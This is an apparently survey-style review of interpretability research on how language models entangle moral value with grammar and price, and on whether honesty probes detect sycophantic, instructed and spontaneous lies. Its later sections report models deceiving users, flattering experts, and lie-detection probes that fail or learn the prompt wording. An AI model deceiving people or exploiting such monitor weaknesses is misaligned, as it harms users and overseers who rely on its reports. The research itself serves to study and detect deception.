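A sentence that describes a noble act in bad grammar can show whether one kind of value distorts a model's judgment of another. The matched phrases of Liga and colleagues could not show this, because each pair varied only one norm. In *Value Entanglement*, Seong Hah Cho, Junyi Li and Anna Leshinskaya crossed moral value first with grammaticality and then with price. Grammar is a norm domain, but price is not, since a cheap watch breaks no rule. If morality overlaps with price as much as with grammar, the overlap is not specific to norms.

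### Seventeen actions at four levels of error and price

The researchers took 17 actions, seven of them good, three neutral and seven bad, and wrote four versions of each, every version with more grammatical errors than the last. Two groups of 67 English speakers rated these 68 sentences from −10 to 10, one group for morality and the other for grammaticality. Their mean ratings for one action were as follows:

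| Version | Grammaticality | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donate my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 0.83 | 8.56 |
| I donating my kidney save a stranger's life. | −3.71 | 9.53 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | −7.00 | 8.66 |

Across all 68 sentences, the two human ratings had a correlation of only 0.05. The sentences have some flaws. The second version above is correct English in the present tense, but the raters marked it down. Another sentence that supposedly contains an error got 8.56 for grammaticality.

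A second set of 68 sentences combines each of the same 17 actions with a background object at four price levels. The kidney donor, for example, now notices a watch on the nurse's wrist, which is a $25 Casio, a $450 Seiko, a $7,500 Omega or a $39,500 Patek Philippe. The correlation between moral ratings and prices was again 0.05.

Models then rated the sentences in random groups of ten, for one kind of value at a time. For price, they rated the value of the purchasable object from −10 (almost nothing) to 10 (more than a million dollars).

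### How moral content distorts the ratings

The correlation between morality and grammaticality ratings was 0.46 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 in Google's Gemma 3 27B. For example, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammaticality rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about funding clean water with "my retirement saving", which contains an error. People rated the grammaticality of the two sentences 8.22 and 4.95, respectively.

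The models' ratings of grammar and price often followed moral content, but there was almost no distortion in the other direction. In every chat model, moral ratings had a correlation of at least 0.91 with human moral ratings and less than 0.1 with human ratings of grammaticality. The table shows correlations for a selection of models.

| Model | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Price ratings with real prices | Price ratings with the model's moral ratings |
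|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

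According to the paper's discussion, large closed models did not show the confusion in their behaviour. This is true of the strongest ones, but the small closed models GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite still mixed morality with price, and the older GPT-3.5 mixed it with both price and grammar. Some models with public weights, such as Kimi K2.5, kept all three apart. Whether a model's weights are public is therefore a poor predictor of the confusion. Size is also a poor predictor, since parameter count had almost no correlation with either effect.

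The wording of the prompt mattered much more. Under the standard prompt, 11 models with public weights mixed morality with grammar to a statistically significant degree, and 19 mixed it with price. When the researchers asked these models to reason step by step before each rating, the mixing disappeared in all 11 and remained in only 4 of the 19. Adding a definition of each kind of value left it in 6 of the 11 and 5 of the 19. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the correlation between moral and price ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.01 once the prompt defined economic value as a market price, so the high correlation probably came from a misreading of the question. Adding sample ratings to the prompt did not reduce the mixing in the same way, and in Qwen2.5 7B it raised the correlation between morality and grammar from 0.48 to 0.72.

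Most of these models can therefore distinguish the kinds of value, but often confuse them when answering immediately. Strong models may avoid the confusion because their internal directions are further apart, or because they correct for the overlap before answering. Ratings alone do not show which explanation is correct.

### Correlated readings and the angle between directions

Cho and colleagues computed three difference-of-means directions inside the models, each from a separate set of examples. The moral direction came from 48 sentences about heroic acts and 48 about atrocities, such as setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. The grammar direction came from correct and incorrect versions of everyday sentences, and the price direction came from names of expensive and cheap things, such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg.

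Each direction passed a test on new material. Readings along the moral direction tracked human ratings of 464 moral scenarios, and the grammar direction separated new correct sentences from incorrect ones. Readings along the price direction correlated with the real prices of other objects at 0.77 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.78 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.49 in Mistral Small 24B. None of the directions tracked the size of animals, the temperature of American states or the wetness of weather, so they did not respond to every quantity that can be high or low.

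The researchers then took a reading for each of the 68 sentences along each direction. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammar readings correlated at 0.75. As with the ratings, moral content affected the grammar readings, but grammatical errors had no significant effect on the moral readings.

The paper describes the directions as very close to one another, but a correlation between readings is not a cosine. Suppose that the unit directions m for morality and g for grammaticality have a cosine of 0.2, and that the hidden state of a sentence is

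h = 10M m + 2G g

where M is 1 for a good act and −1 for a bad one, and G is 1 for correct grammar and −1 for errors. M and G are independent, as in the study. The readings are

h · m = 10M + 0.4G

h · g = 2M + 2G

and their correlation is 20.8 / √(100.16 × 8) = 0.73, although the cosine is only 0.2. The grammar reading depends on morality as much as on grammar, because moral content moves the hidden state five times as far. The moral reading hardly depends on grammar at all. A small overlap between the directions, together with a large difference in how strongly the two kinds of value affect the hidden state, is therefore enough to produce both the high correlation and the asymmetry.

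More direct evidence on the angle comes from an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. The directions were built from contrasting descriptions, such as "ethical" and "unethical" for morality, or "well written" and "poorly written" for grammar. These two directions correlated at 0.58, but each correlated at only 0.04 with a direction for physical movement. However, the grammar direction was a poor measure of grammar. Its readings correlated at 0.14 with human ratings of grammaticality and 0.68 with human ratings of morality, so it may mostly represent the difference between praise and criticism.

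### A relation that changes sign between layers

The moral and price readings are harder to fit to a single axis. In early layers of the three main models, their correlations were positive, from 0.25 to 0.37. In middle layers they were negative, at −0.80 in Qwen2.5 7B, −0.56 in Mistral Small 24B and −0.47 in Gemma 2 9B. If a model represented everything good along one fixed axis, good deeds would not get low price readings.

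The negative correlation also does not match the model's behaviour. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, sentences about bad acts score higher on the price direction, but the model's final ratings give the objects in those sentences lower prices. The price direction in those layers probably does not determine the rating, or later layers reverse its effect.

The choice of examples also had a large effect. To check whether famous brands were responsible for the overlap, the researchers replaced brand names in the price examples with generic descriptions and computed the direction again. The overlap persisted, so brand names cannot fully explain it. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the highest correlation between moral and price readings was 0.95 with the generic direction and 0.15 with the original one. The two price directions had a cosine of only 0.18 at the relevant layer, even though both should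 represent price. Any figure for the overlap between morality and price in that model therefore depends as much on the list of objects as on the model.

Cho and colleagues found that the overlap is already present in the base versions of all three models, where moral readings correlated significantly with both grammar and price readings. Consistent with this, Reblitz-Richardson followed a base model through its early training and found that the directions for different moral foundations acquired their common part before the probes reached full accuracy. A plausible cause is the shared vocabulary of praise and blame that Hoffman pointed out. Later training also matters. In Mistral Small 24B, the correlations of the base and instruction-tuned versions differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price at the layers compared, so in both cases the two versions' correlations had opposite signs.

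### What happens when the moral direction is reversed

To test whether moral content causes the errors in the other ratings, the researchers intervened on the moral direction while the models rated sentences. Ordinary directional ablation did not work reliably, so they subtracted the component twice:

h′ = h − 2(h · u)u

This turns a reading of 5 into −5, so double ablation is a reversal and not a removal.

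In Qwen2.5 7B, reversing the moral direction in a middle layer lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings also became more accurate. Its ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change. The pattern was similar in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B.

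On the one-axis view, reversing the common direction should have made the grammar ratings worse. They improved instead, which means that the model holds information about grammar and price outside the moral direction, and that moral content interferes with the use of that information. The mixed view is consistent with this, but the separate-norms view cannot easily explain why an intervention on morality changes grammar ratings at all.

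It is less clear why reversal succeeded where removal failed. If a price rating were the true price plus a moral bias, reversal would flip the sign of the bias without shrinking it, and accuracy would not improve. One possible explanation is that moral content adds the same bias b by two routes, only one of which passes through the edited direction and layer. The total bias is then 2b. Removal leaves b, while reversal gives −b + b = 0. Other routes probably existed, because each intervention changed one layer at a time, and the paper suggests that morality may be represented redundantly. If this explanation is right, the improvement depends on how closely the two routes cancel, so 0.55 does not measure how accurate the model would be without moral interference.

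The reverse experiments were less informative. Reversing the grammar direction made grammar ratings worse and affected moral ratings much less. Reversing the price direction did not change even the price ratings, perhaps because they were already so inaccurate, so this experiment could not test whether price interferes with moral ratings.

All these outcomes are ratings. The study did not test whether a model's grammar gets worse when it writes about a crime, or whether reversing the moral direction changes how the model treats a user.

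### Rare sentences and unpleasant ones

Bad grammar and atrocities are both uncommon in text, so a model could confuse them for that reason. The researchers measured how improbable each sentence was for Qwen2.5 7B. Improbable sentences did get lower grammar ratings, but the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was still 0.49 after adjusting for probability. It was 0.40 in a new set of sentences with equal probability at each level of error. Improbability therefore does not explain the correlation, at least in that model.

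Valence is a more serious alternative explanation, because the good acts in these sentences are also pleasant. To test this, Cho and colleagues wrote sentences about pleasant and unpleasant things with no moral content, such as a hot bath on a cold day and a dead rat behind a cupboard, and crossed them with the same levels of error and price.

For grammar, the correlation with pleasantness was lower than the correlation with morality in all 11 models, and on average less than half as large. It was statistically significant only in Gemma 3 4B. This is good evidence that moral content matters beyond pleasantness, but it does not rule out an effect of pleasantness. The correlation with pleasantness was still positive in all 11 models, and it could be weaker partly because a dead rat is much less unpleasant than a massacre.

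Valence had a significant effect for price in 8 of the 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the main example for the ablation result, price ratings correlated at 0.85 with pleasantness and 0.73 with morality. The researchers also wrote sentences in which pleasantness and morality conflict, such as one about a market trader who has a terrible morning but returns an old man's overpayment. In these sentences, after adjustment for valence, moral ratings still correlated at 0.46 with price ratings and 0.30 with grammar ratings. However, this second test focused on one model and took its reference ratings from Claude Opus 4.8. Morality and valence also still correlated at 0.57 to 0.67 in this test.

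The paper concludes that the confusion reflects moral value specifically. This is reasonable for grammar, but for price the evidence suggests that both moral value and valence contribute, in proportions that differ between models.

### Good and bad as the main dimension of word meaning

Older work on human language would also predict an overlap between different kinds of good. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between opposites, such as warm–cold or beautiful–ugly. Three dimensions accounted for most of the differences in the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Evaluation was the most important, and the same three dimensions appeared in many countries.

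*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) looked for this structure in the vectors that models assign to single words before any layer has processed them. The study used 28 scales, including kind–cruel and foolish–wise, and computed a direction for each from ten pairs of opposites. It then measured where 301 words fell along each direction and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. In three Gemma 3 models, correlations for individual scales ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

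Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which data vary most. In the readings of the 301 words, the first three components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance, compared with about 11% expected from 28 unrelated scales of equal spread. The first component separated good from bad in all three models. The second separated bland words from vivid ones, such as "plain" from "spicy", and did not match potency well. The third roughly matched activity.

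A follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026), examined the middle layers of two Llama models, where researchers usually steer, using 360 words and 32 scales. Three components explained more than 70% of the variance in the words' readings. For the 32 directions themselves, the share was just over 45% in the model with 3 billion parameters and just over 33% in the one with 70 billion. Perpendicular directions would give 9%, so the directions do overlap, but much less than the readings suggest. The sentences about kidneys and watches showed the same gap between correlated readings and cosines. Words for kind things are often also words for soft and beautiful things, so readings on those scales correlate even where the directions differ.

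A good–bad component is the largest part of what the scales have in common, but the first three components together explain less than half of the variance among the directions. The set includes scales such as soft–hard, on which neither end is right or wrong, so the overlap between these scales and the others cannot come from norm-following.

### Side effects that grow with the cosine

Both studies also tested whether the overlap affects models' outputs. For example, Kozlowski and colleagues shifted the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". They repeated this for every word and every pair of scales. The higher the cosine between two directions, the more a shift along one changed answers about the other. Many pairs had cosines below 0.05 and showed little effect, while many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3.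 For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, the shift changed the probability of an answer by about 10 percentage points.

In the middle layers, Kozlowski and Boutyline changed the hidden state only at the tokens of the word in question, not at the token where the model chooses its answer. The intervention therefore had to work through the word's meaning and could not simply make "beautiful" or "kind" a more likely next word. Side effects again grew with the cosine. They were far smaller in the 70-billion model, but the intended effect of steering was also about ten times smaller. Larger models may be harder to steer this way in general, without separating the scales any further.

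These results confirm that models' answers show the effect the steering formula predicts for readings along a second direction. They also suggest that side effects between norm domains should be modest and uneven, because the cosines are modest and uneven. Neither study removed the good–bad component and steered again, so it is unknown how much of the side effects comes from that component.

An overlap can contain real information about what words suggest to people. When Kozlowski and colleagues transformed the word vectors so that they varied equally in all directions, a procedure that other researchers use to reduce side effects, the match with human ratings fell by about 20%. But people who associate softness with kindness can still judge the grammar of a sentence about a murder. The problem in models that confuse moral and grammatical value is that the association affects a judgment to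 which it is irrelevant.

### Pleasantness, evaluation or agreement

If the common part is not specifically moral, it could be plain valence, a broader sense of evaluation, or something closer to agreement. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue for an axis that combines valence with assent (the model's acceptance of a claim). They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 134 statements about values, for example that abortion should be legal, and took the first principal component of its hidden states at the point of decision. This component explained 26% of the variance in the layer they chose and correlated with the model's decision at 0.89.

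Steering along the direction also changed how the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. It shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana", so the direction was not just a preference for one answer position. Readings along the direction correlated at 0.96 with readings along a valence axis computed from single words. For simple claims about the order of letters, they correlated at 0.995 with readings along a truth axis.

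Pleasantness cannot explain that last result, because the order of "a" and "b" is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Agreement can explain it, because the model answered "right" or "wrong" about letters and expressed support or opposition about values. In smaller models, the axis also matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones. The axis may therefore represent the model's verdict on any subject, which would also fit the shared evaluation heads that Liga and colleagues found. The figures of 0.96 and 0.995 are again correlations between readings and do not give the angle between the axes.

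Steering along a common axis of agreement can change a whole chain of reasoning as well as single words. When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards a false answer and asked it to reason first, it often invented a matching argument, for example that "ice" precedes "house" because "i" comes before "h". They found such effects in all eight models they tested. The experiments concern what the model endorses, not whether it behaves well.

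Agreement is a less convincing explanation for the overlap in *Value Entanglement*, where the directions came from sentences and object names rather than verdicts. Broad evaluation, which includes valence as a large part, fits those results better. It would explain why morality overlaps with price, which is not a norm, and why mentioning a hot bath can raise the estimated price of a watch. It does not explain why moral content affects grammar ratings more than pleasantness does, so some of the overlap may be specific to norms. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap between kinds of value also underlies emergent misalignment, but they have not tested this.

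Valence may not be a single direction either. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports a valence direction, computed from short emotional stories, that closely followed human judgments of pleasantness in seven of 14 models. In Qwen3-4B, a probe trained on the hidden states ranked a positive film review above a negative one 90.9% of the time. After the researchers projected out the valence direction and retrained the probe, it still did so 90.7% of the time. So if two norms still overlap after a study removes one valence direction, valence could still explain the overlap.

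## Honesty and truth probes tested on other kinds of truth and lying

Comparing the direction for honesty with the direction for manners assumes that honesty has a single direction. If a probe that detects false statements about geography misses a lie told to please a user, then "the honesty direction" covers several things, and its cosine similarity with the direction for any other norm depends on which kind of lie the researcher used to find it.

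In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that true and false statements separate along a line in the hidden states of language models, and several groups found that such truth directions carried over to new topics. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and Azizian and colleagues (2025) found nearly perpendicular truth directions for different tasks. Critics concluded that models represent truth in several different ways. Two papers from 2024 suggested a compromise. Bürger and colleagues showed that a plane, rather than a line, could account for the failures on negation. Liu and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset lost about 25% accuracy on others, but a probe trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well.

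### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of material, covering five kinds of truth. For four of them, they collected about 1,200 statements each, half of them false: logical, definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical (the boiling point of water) and fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor). For the fifth, ethical truth, they used 4,000 short scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark. In each scenario, the user describes an action and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

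They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again while posing as an expert with a firm opinion, such as a physics professor at Stanford. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the expert's answer, which happened on only 8.5% of questions. In the matching honest case, the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. For the second kind, the user asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement violated that request, so the researchers counted true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

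The probes were logistic regressions on the hidden state averaged over the reply. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random honest example above a random dishonest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | New examples from the same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
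| The five kinds of truth | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | About as high as the best single-domain probe |

Probes for ethical and factual truth transferred well in both directions. The ethical examples include a verdict, such as "This is wrong", which is true of theft and false of a kindness. The probe therefore seems to separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones, rather than good actions from bad ones. This is evidence that the model represents a moral verdict as a claim that can be true or false, much like a factual claim. Testing whether good conduct itself lies along the truth direction would require a probe on descriptions of the actions without verdicts.

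The failure on sycophancy can also be interpreted differently. A model that defers to a physics professor may have changed its mind, in which case its new answer is not a lie. Consistent with this, the model deferred more often when it was less confident in its first answer. But the results stayed the same when the researchers kept only the cases with a confident first answer, or only those with a correct one. This weakens that interpretation but does not rule it out, because an expert's word can also change a confident opinion.

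A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 on the expectation-inverted lies, and one that tracked honesty as the researchers defined it would score near 1. The actual score of about 0.55 fits neither. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) helps explain the 0.28 in the opposite direction. It studies a simple game in which a model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. In a Gemma-2-9B model that Jayabahu had trained to play the game, such a probe scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, which shows that they still encoded the truth and that the first probe had learned to read the required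 answer.

The prompt in this game states the bit outright, which makes it easy to recover, and Jayabahu does not claim to explain other studies. But the data of Ying and colleagues contain the same ambiguity. The user wants to hear the true statements in the ordinary data and the false ones in the inverted set. A probe trained only on the inverted set can partly learn that false statements are the good ones, and then it will rank ordinary statements in the wrong order.

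### A cosine weighted by the spread of the data

The plain cosine was a poor guide to which probes would transfer. It was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with almost perfect transfer. Ying and colleagues replaced it with a cosine weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, which records how much the hidden states vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together:

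cos_Σ(a, b) = (aᵀΣb) / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Suppose that two probes have the weights a = (1, 3, 0) and b = (1, 0, 3). Their plain cosine is 1/10. If the hidden states have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along each of the other two, the weighted cosine is 100/109, or about 0.92. The probes' weights differ only in the low-variance dimensions, so the probes rank the examples in almost the same order. Real hidden states have thousands of such dimensions, and a probe's weights on them are mostly noise.

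Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with directions for lying computed from role-play. The weighted cosine again predicted transfer better, but by a smaller margin (R² = 0.67, compared with 0.41).

The 0.98 figure is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Its numerator, aᵀΣb, is the covariance of those scores. If probe b is nearly perfect in its own domain, any probe whose scores correlate with b's must also do well there. Al Zami and colleagues make a similar point about their own result.

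The weighted cosine is therefore the right measure for predicting whether a lie detector will work on new material. A high value is not conclusive evidence of a shared representation, though, since it can arise merely because one kind of content moves the hidden state much more than the other. The correlated readings for the sentences about kidneys and watches have the same weakness.

### Separating general directions from specific ones

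To find out whether general and specific directions exist side by side, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the data one after another:

1. Train a probe on all domains together and keep its direction.
2. Project that direction out of every hidden state and train a new probe on what is left. Repeating this gave five general directions, all perpendicular to one another.
3. Do the same with groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, to remove what only some of them share.
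4. Train probes on each domain alone, using whatever information remains.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical truth to 100% on a scenario about insider trading. The directions from the last step worked well in their own domains but performed close to chance in the others. The same model therefore contains both general and domain-specific directions, as the mixed view predicts. After the researchers removed the best general direction, another one perpendicular to it still worked across the domains, so the general information does not fit on one axis.

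A second experiment looked for directions shared by some domains but not all. The researchers erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognise truth in one domain, then retrained the probes for the other domains. Each retrained probe still worked perfectly on its own domain, but now failed on some of the others. The researchers then fitted a model of which domains share which directions. In this model, most of the information was in directions shared by three to six domains, and little was in directions that serve all domains or only one.

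As Ying and colleagues acknowledge, a general direction can separate true from false statements in every domain without capturing anything the domains share. Suppose that true and false statements differ only along a direction p in one domain, and only along a perpendicular direction q in another. A probe with the weights p + q separates both sets, because only its p component contributes in the first domain and only its q component in the second. Success on all domains after training on all of them is therefore compatible even with the separate-norms view.

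A stricter test leaves the target domain out of the training data. Al Zami and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3-70B on six datasets, five of them from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.73 on the others. Probes trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth averaged 0.85, so some of what they learned applies to kinds of lies that were not in their training data. But more variety did not always help. In a separate test on the same model, a direction computed from 150 varied role-play questions scored 0.88, while one computed from the best single family of questions scored 0.91.

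### What general and specific directions do to answers

Ying and colleagues then steered the smaller Llama-3.1-8B along the directions they had found. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Steering along domain-specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07.

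These effects are small. A change of 0.05 raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The effects were larger where the model already strongly preferred the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11, and close to zero where it preferred the wrong one. The useful directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but it favored the wrong one.

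Ying and colleagues infer that general directions are suitable for monitoring, while changing behaviour seems to require specific ones. The first claim is well supported, though a new kind of lie can still escape a broadly trained probe. The second claim rests on a test of factual knowledge. A direction that partly represents resistance to flattery can help little when nobody is flattering the model, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A fair test of a general honesty direction would use prompts that encourage the model to say something it represents as false.

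### Sycophancy after post-training

The gap between sycophancy and other lies comes partly from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B, and the probe directions were also less similar. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift could explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models.

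Two results make that explanation doubtful. In the Qwen models, the shift appeared only when the researchers changed how strongly the fitting procedure penalised large weights, so it depends partly on how they fitted the probes. Jayabahu shows how much fitting can matter. Fourteen prompts for the same Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.08 and 1.00 when each had its own newly fitted probe, but between 0.88 and 1.00 when a single fixed probe was used for all of them. Comparisons of base and chat models also use a new probe for each model.

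In the second result, Pandey trained two models to be less sycophantic by showing them pairs of better and worse replies. The rate of wrong agreement fell from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a Gemma model. Transfer between sycophancy and false statements changed by less than 0.03 in both. If the distance between the two representations caused sycophancy, reducing sycophancy should have brought them closer together.

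### Shared heads and diverging directions

Pandey also reached an apparently opposite conclusion about the relation between sycophancy and lying. For each attention head in twelve models, Pandey compared what the head writes into the hidden state when a user is wrong and when the user is right, then did the same for false and true statements on their own. Pandey measured the head's importance for each task by the length of the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, 21 of the 32 most important heads were the same for both tasks, compared with one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the shared proportion ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. When seven models were told outright to lie, 25% to 74% of the important heads were shared with sycophancy.

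The shared heads may write different vectors for the two tasks, as they do for opinions, which could explain why the probes failed. Pandey compared these vectors for the 20 most important heads in each of six models, and the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across models. In most of the models, a few heads wrote in nearly unrelated or opposite directions for the two tasks.

That cannot be the whole answer, because some of Pandey's probes did transfer. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts and tested on false statements scored 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey's explanation is that a probe fitted to the full hidden state picks up details specific to its task, while a difference of means keeps mostly the shared part. However, the probes in this transfer test were logistic regressions on the full hidden state, the same type Ying and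 colleagues used.

The timing of the measurement may matter more. Pandey read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just after the user had asked "Am I correct?" A probe can detect the model's assessment of the user's claim there, and that assessment should resemble its assessment of any other claim. Ying and colleagues read the hidden state during the reply, and only in cases where the model had agreed with the user. A model could use the same internal process to judge a flattering falsehood as any other falsehood, yet be in a quite different state while repeating it. The results for Qwen3-8B are consistent with this explanation. It agreed with the mistaken user in every test case, yet a probe trained on its sycophancy prompts recognised false statements with an AUROC of 0.85.

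The shared heads are also not specific to honesty. In Llama-3.1-8B, Pandey compared the 100 sparse autoencoder features most relevant to each task. Sycophancy and false statements shared 41 features, but a task of judging whether film reviews are positive also shared 32 with false statements and 24 with sycophancy. This resembles the general evaluation that Liga and colleagues found for morality and manners. The heads may matter less in the largest models. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the output of the 57 shared heads with its average changed sycophancy by 3.5 percentage points, which is within the noise.

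### Probes that may have learned the prompt

Good transfer, like poor transfer, can be misleading. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe to detect lies about geography in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it on lies about science and history. The AUROC was 1.0, as it was for every other combination of the three topics. This seems to show a single direction for lying across topics.

But every lie in the experiment followed an invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the invitation would score 1.0 on every topic without detecting lying, as Nyoma acknowledges. The AUROC was also at least 0.965 at every layer, including early ones where a model has processed little beyond the words themselves, which adds to the suspicion that the probes detected the invitation. When Nyoma trained probes on one family of models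 and tested them on another with a different way of eliciting lies, the average AUROC fell to 0.82. This is still well above chance, so the probes may have detected more than the prompt template. The steering tests did not support this. In eight attempts, adding the direction to an honest run produced incoherent text rather than a lie, and in another eight, subtracting it from a deceptive run never produced the truth.

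Al Zami and colleagues designed a test in which the wording of a reply can't reveal whether it is a lie. One dataset in Liars' Bench consists of hazardous questions that a model can answer but often claims not to know the answers to. In nearly all the lies, the model denies knowing the answer, so checking replies for a denial gives an AUROC of 0.92 without looking inside the model. The researchers therefore selected the cases in which Llama-3.3-70B had replied with exactly the words "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

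Their best direction from role-play, which contrasts deceptive with honest characters, scored 0.91 on the whole dataset but 0.72 on the identical replies. The best few per cent of 1,000 random directions scored more than 0.73, so 0.72 is not evidence that this direction detects lying. A direction from a different contrast scored 0.79. To find it, the researchers made the model deny knowledge after questions it can answer and after questions nobody can answer, then subtracted the means. The lies and the honest denials still follow different questions, so this direction might detect a difference in topic.

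*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) varies the type of deception separately from the prompt's wording in its training data. It uses 23 pairs of honest and dishonest prompts based on a taxonomy of deception, from white lies to forgery, and another 34 pairs that vary only the wording of the request for honesty.

### Lies on instruction and lies from incentive

Most studies instruct models to lie, but the lies that matter in practice are unrequested. Luikham (2026) compared the two kinds in Llama-3.1-70B in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. Each prompt contained a scenario and a fact. The instructed prompts also told the model to be honest or to deceive, either by inventing something or by leaving something out. The spontaneous prompts only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another model judged whether it had done so.

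Measured during the reply, the directions for spontaneous and instructed lies had a cosine of 0.52 for invention and 0.44 for omission, which corresponds to a shared component of length about 0.7. Probes trained on spontaneous lies classified 98% of the instructed examples correctly, while the best probe trained on instructed lies classified 89% of the spontaneous examples correctly. Spontaneous lies are therefore better training data, perhaps because they contain no instruction that the probe could learn to detect instead.

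Telling the types of lie apart was much harder. When a probe trained on instructed lies sorted spontaneous replies into inventions, omissions and honest answers, it correctly identified 16% of the inventions, 39% of the omissions and more than 99% of the honest answers. Instructed and spontaneous lies seem to differ from honest replies in a broadly similar way, but to share little of the finer differences between types of lie.

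The advantage reversed for steering. A judge model rated deception from 0 to 100, and the table shows the average score when Luikham subtracted or added a direction on the spontaneous prompts.

| Type of lie | No steering | Instructed direction, subtracted / added | Spontaneous direction, subtracted / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 6 | 1 / 85 | 4 / 46 |
| Omission | 50 | 17 / 76 | 14 / 88 |

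The instructed direction was far better than the spontaneous one at inducing inventions, and about as good at suppressing omissions. On instructed prompts, subtracting the instructed direction also reduced inventions much more than subtracting the spontaneous one. Random directions had a sizeable effect too. Among the few scenarios in which the model had invented something, they turned 35% of the replies honest, compared with 97% for the instructed direction and 86% for the spontaneous one.

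The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A probe at that token predicted spontaneous lies with only 53% accuracy. The directions for instructed and spontaneous lying were also almost perpendicular there, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.01 at the layer Luikham examined, slightly above the layers used for steering. Yet each direction changed the model's behaviour in the other setting, even though the cosines alone would suggest that the two kinds of lying are unrelated. The study covers only one model, but it clearly shows that the best steering direction need not come from the position where probes are most accurate.

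### One honesty direction in four new settings

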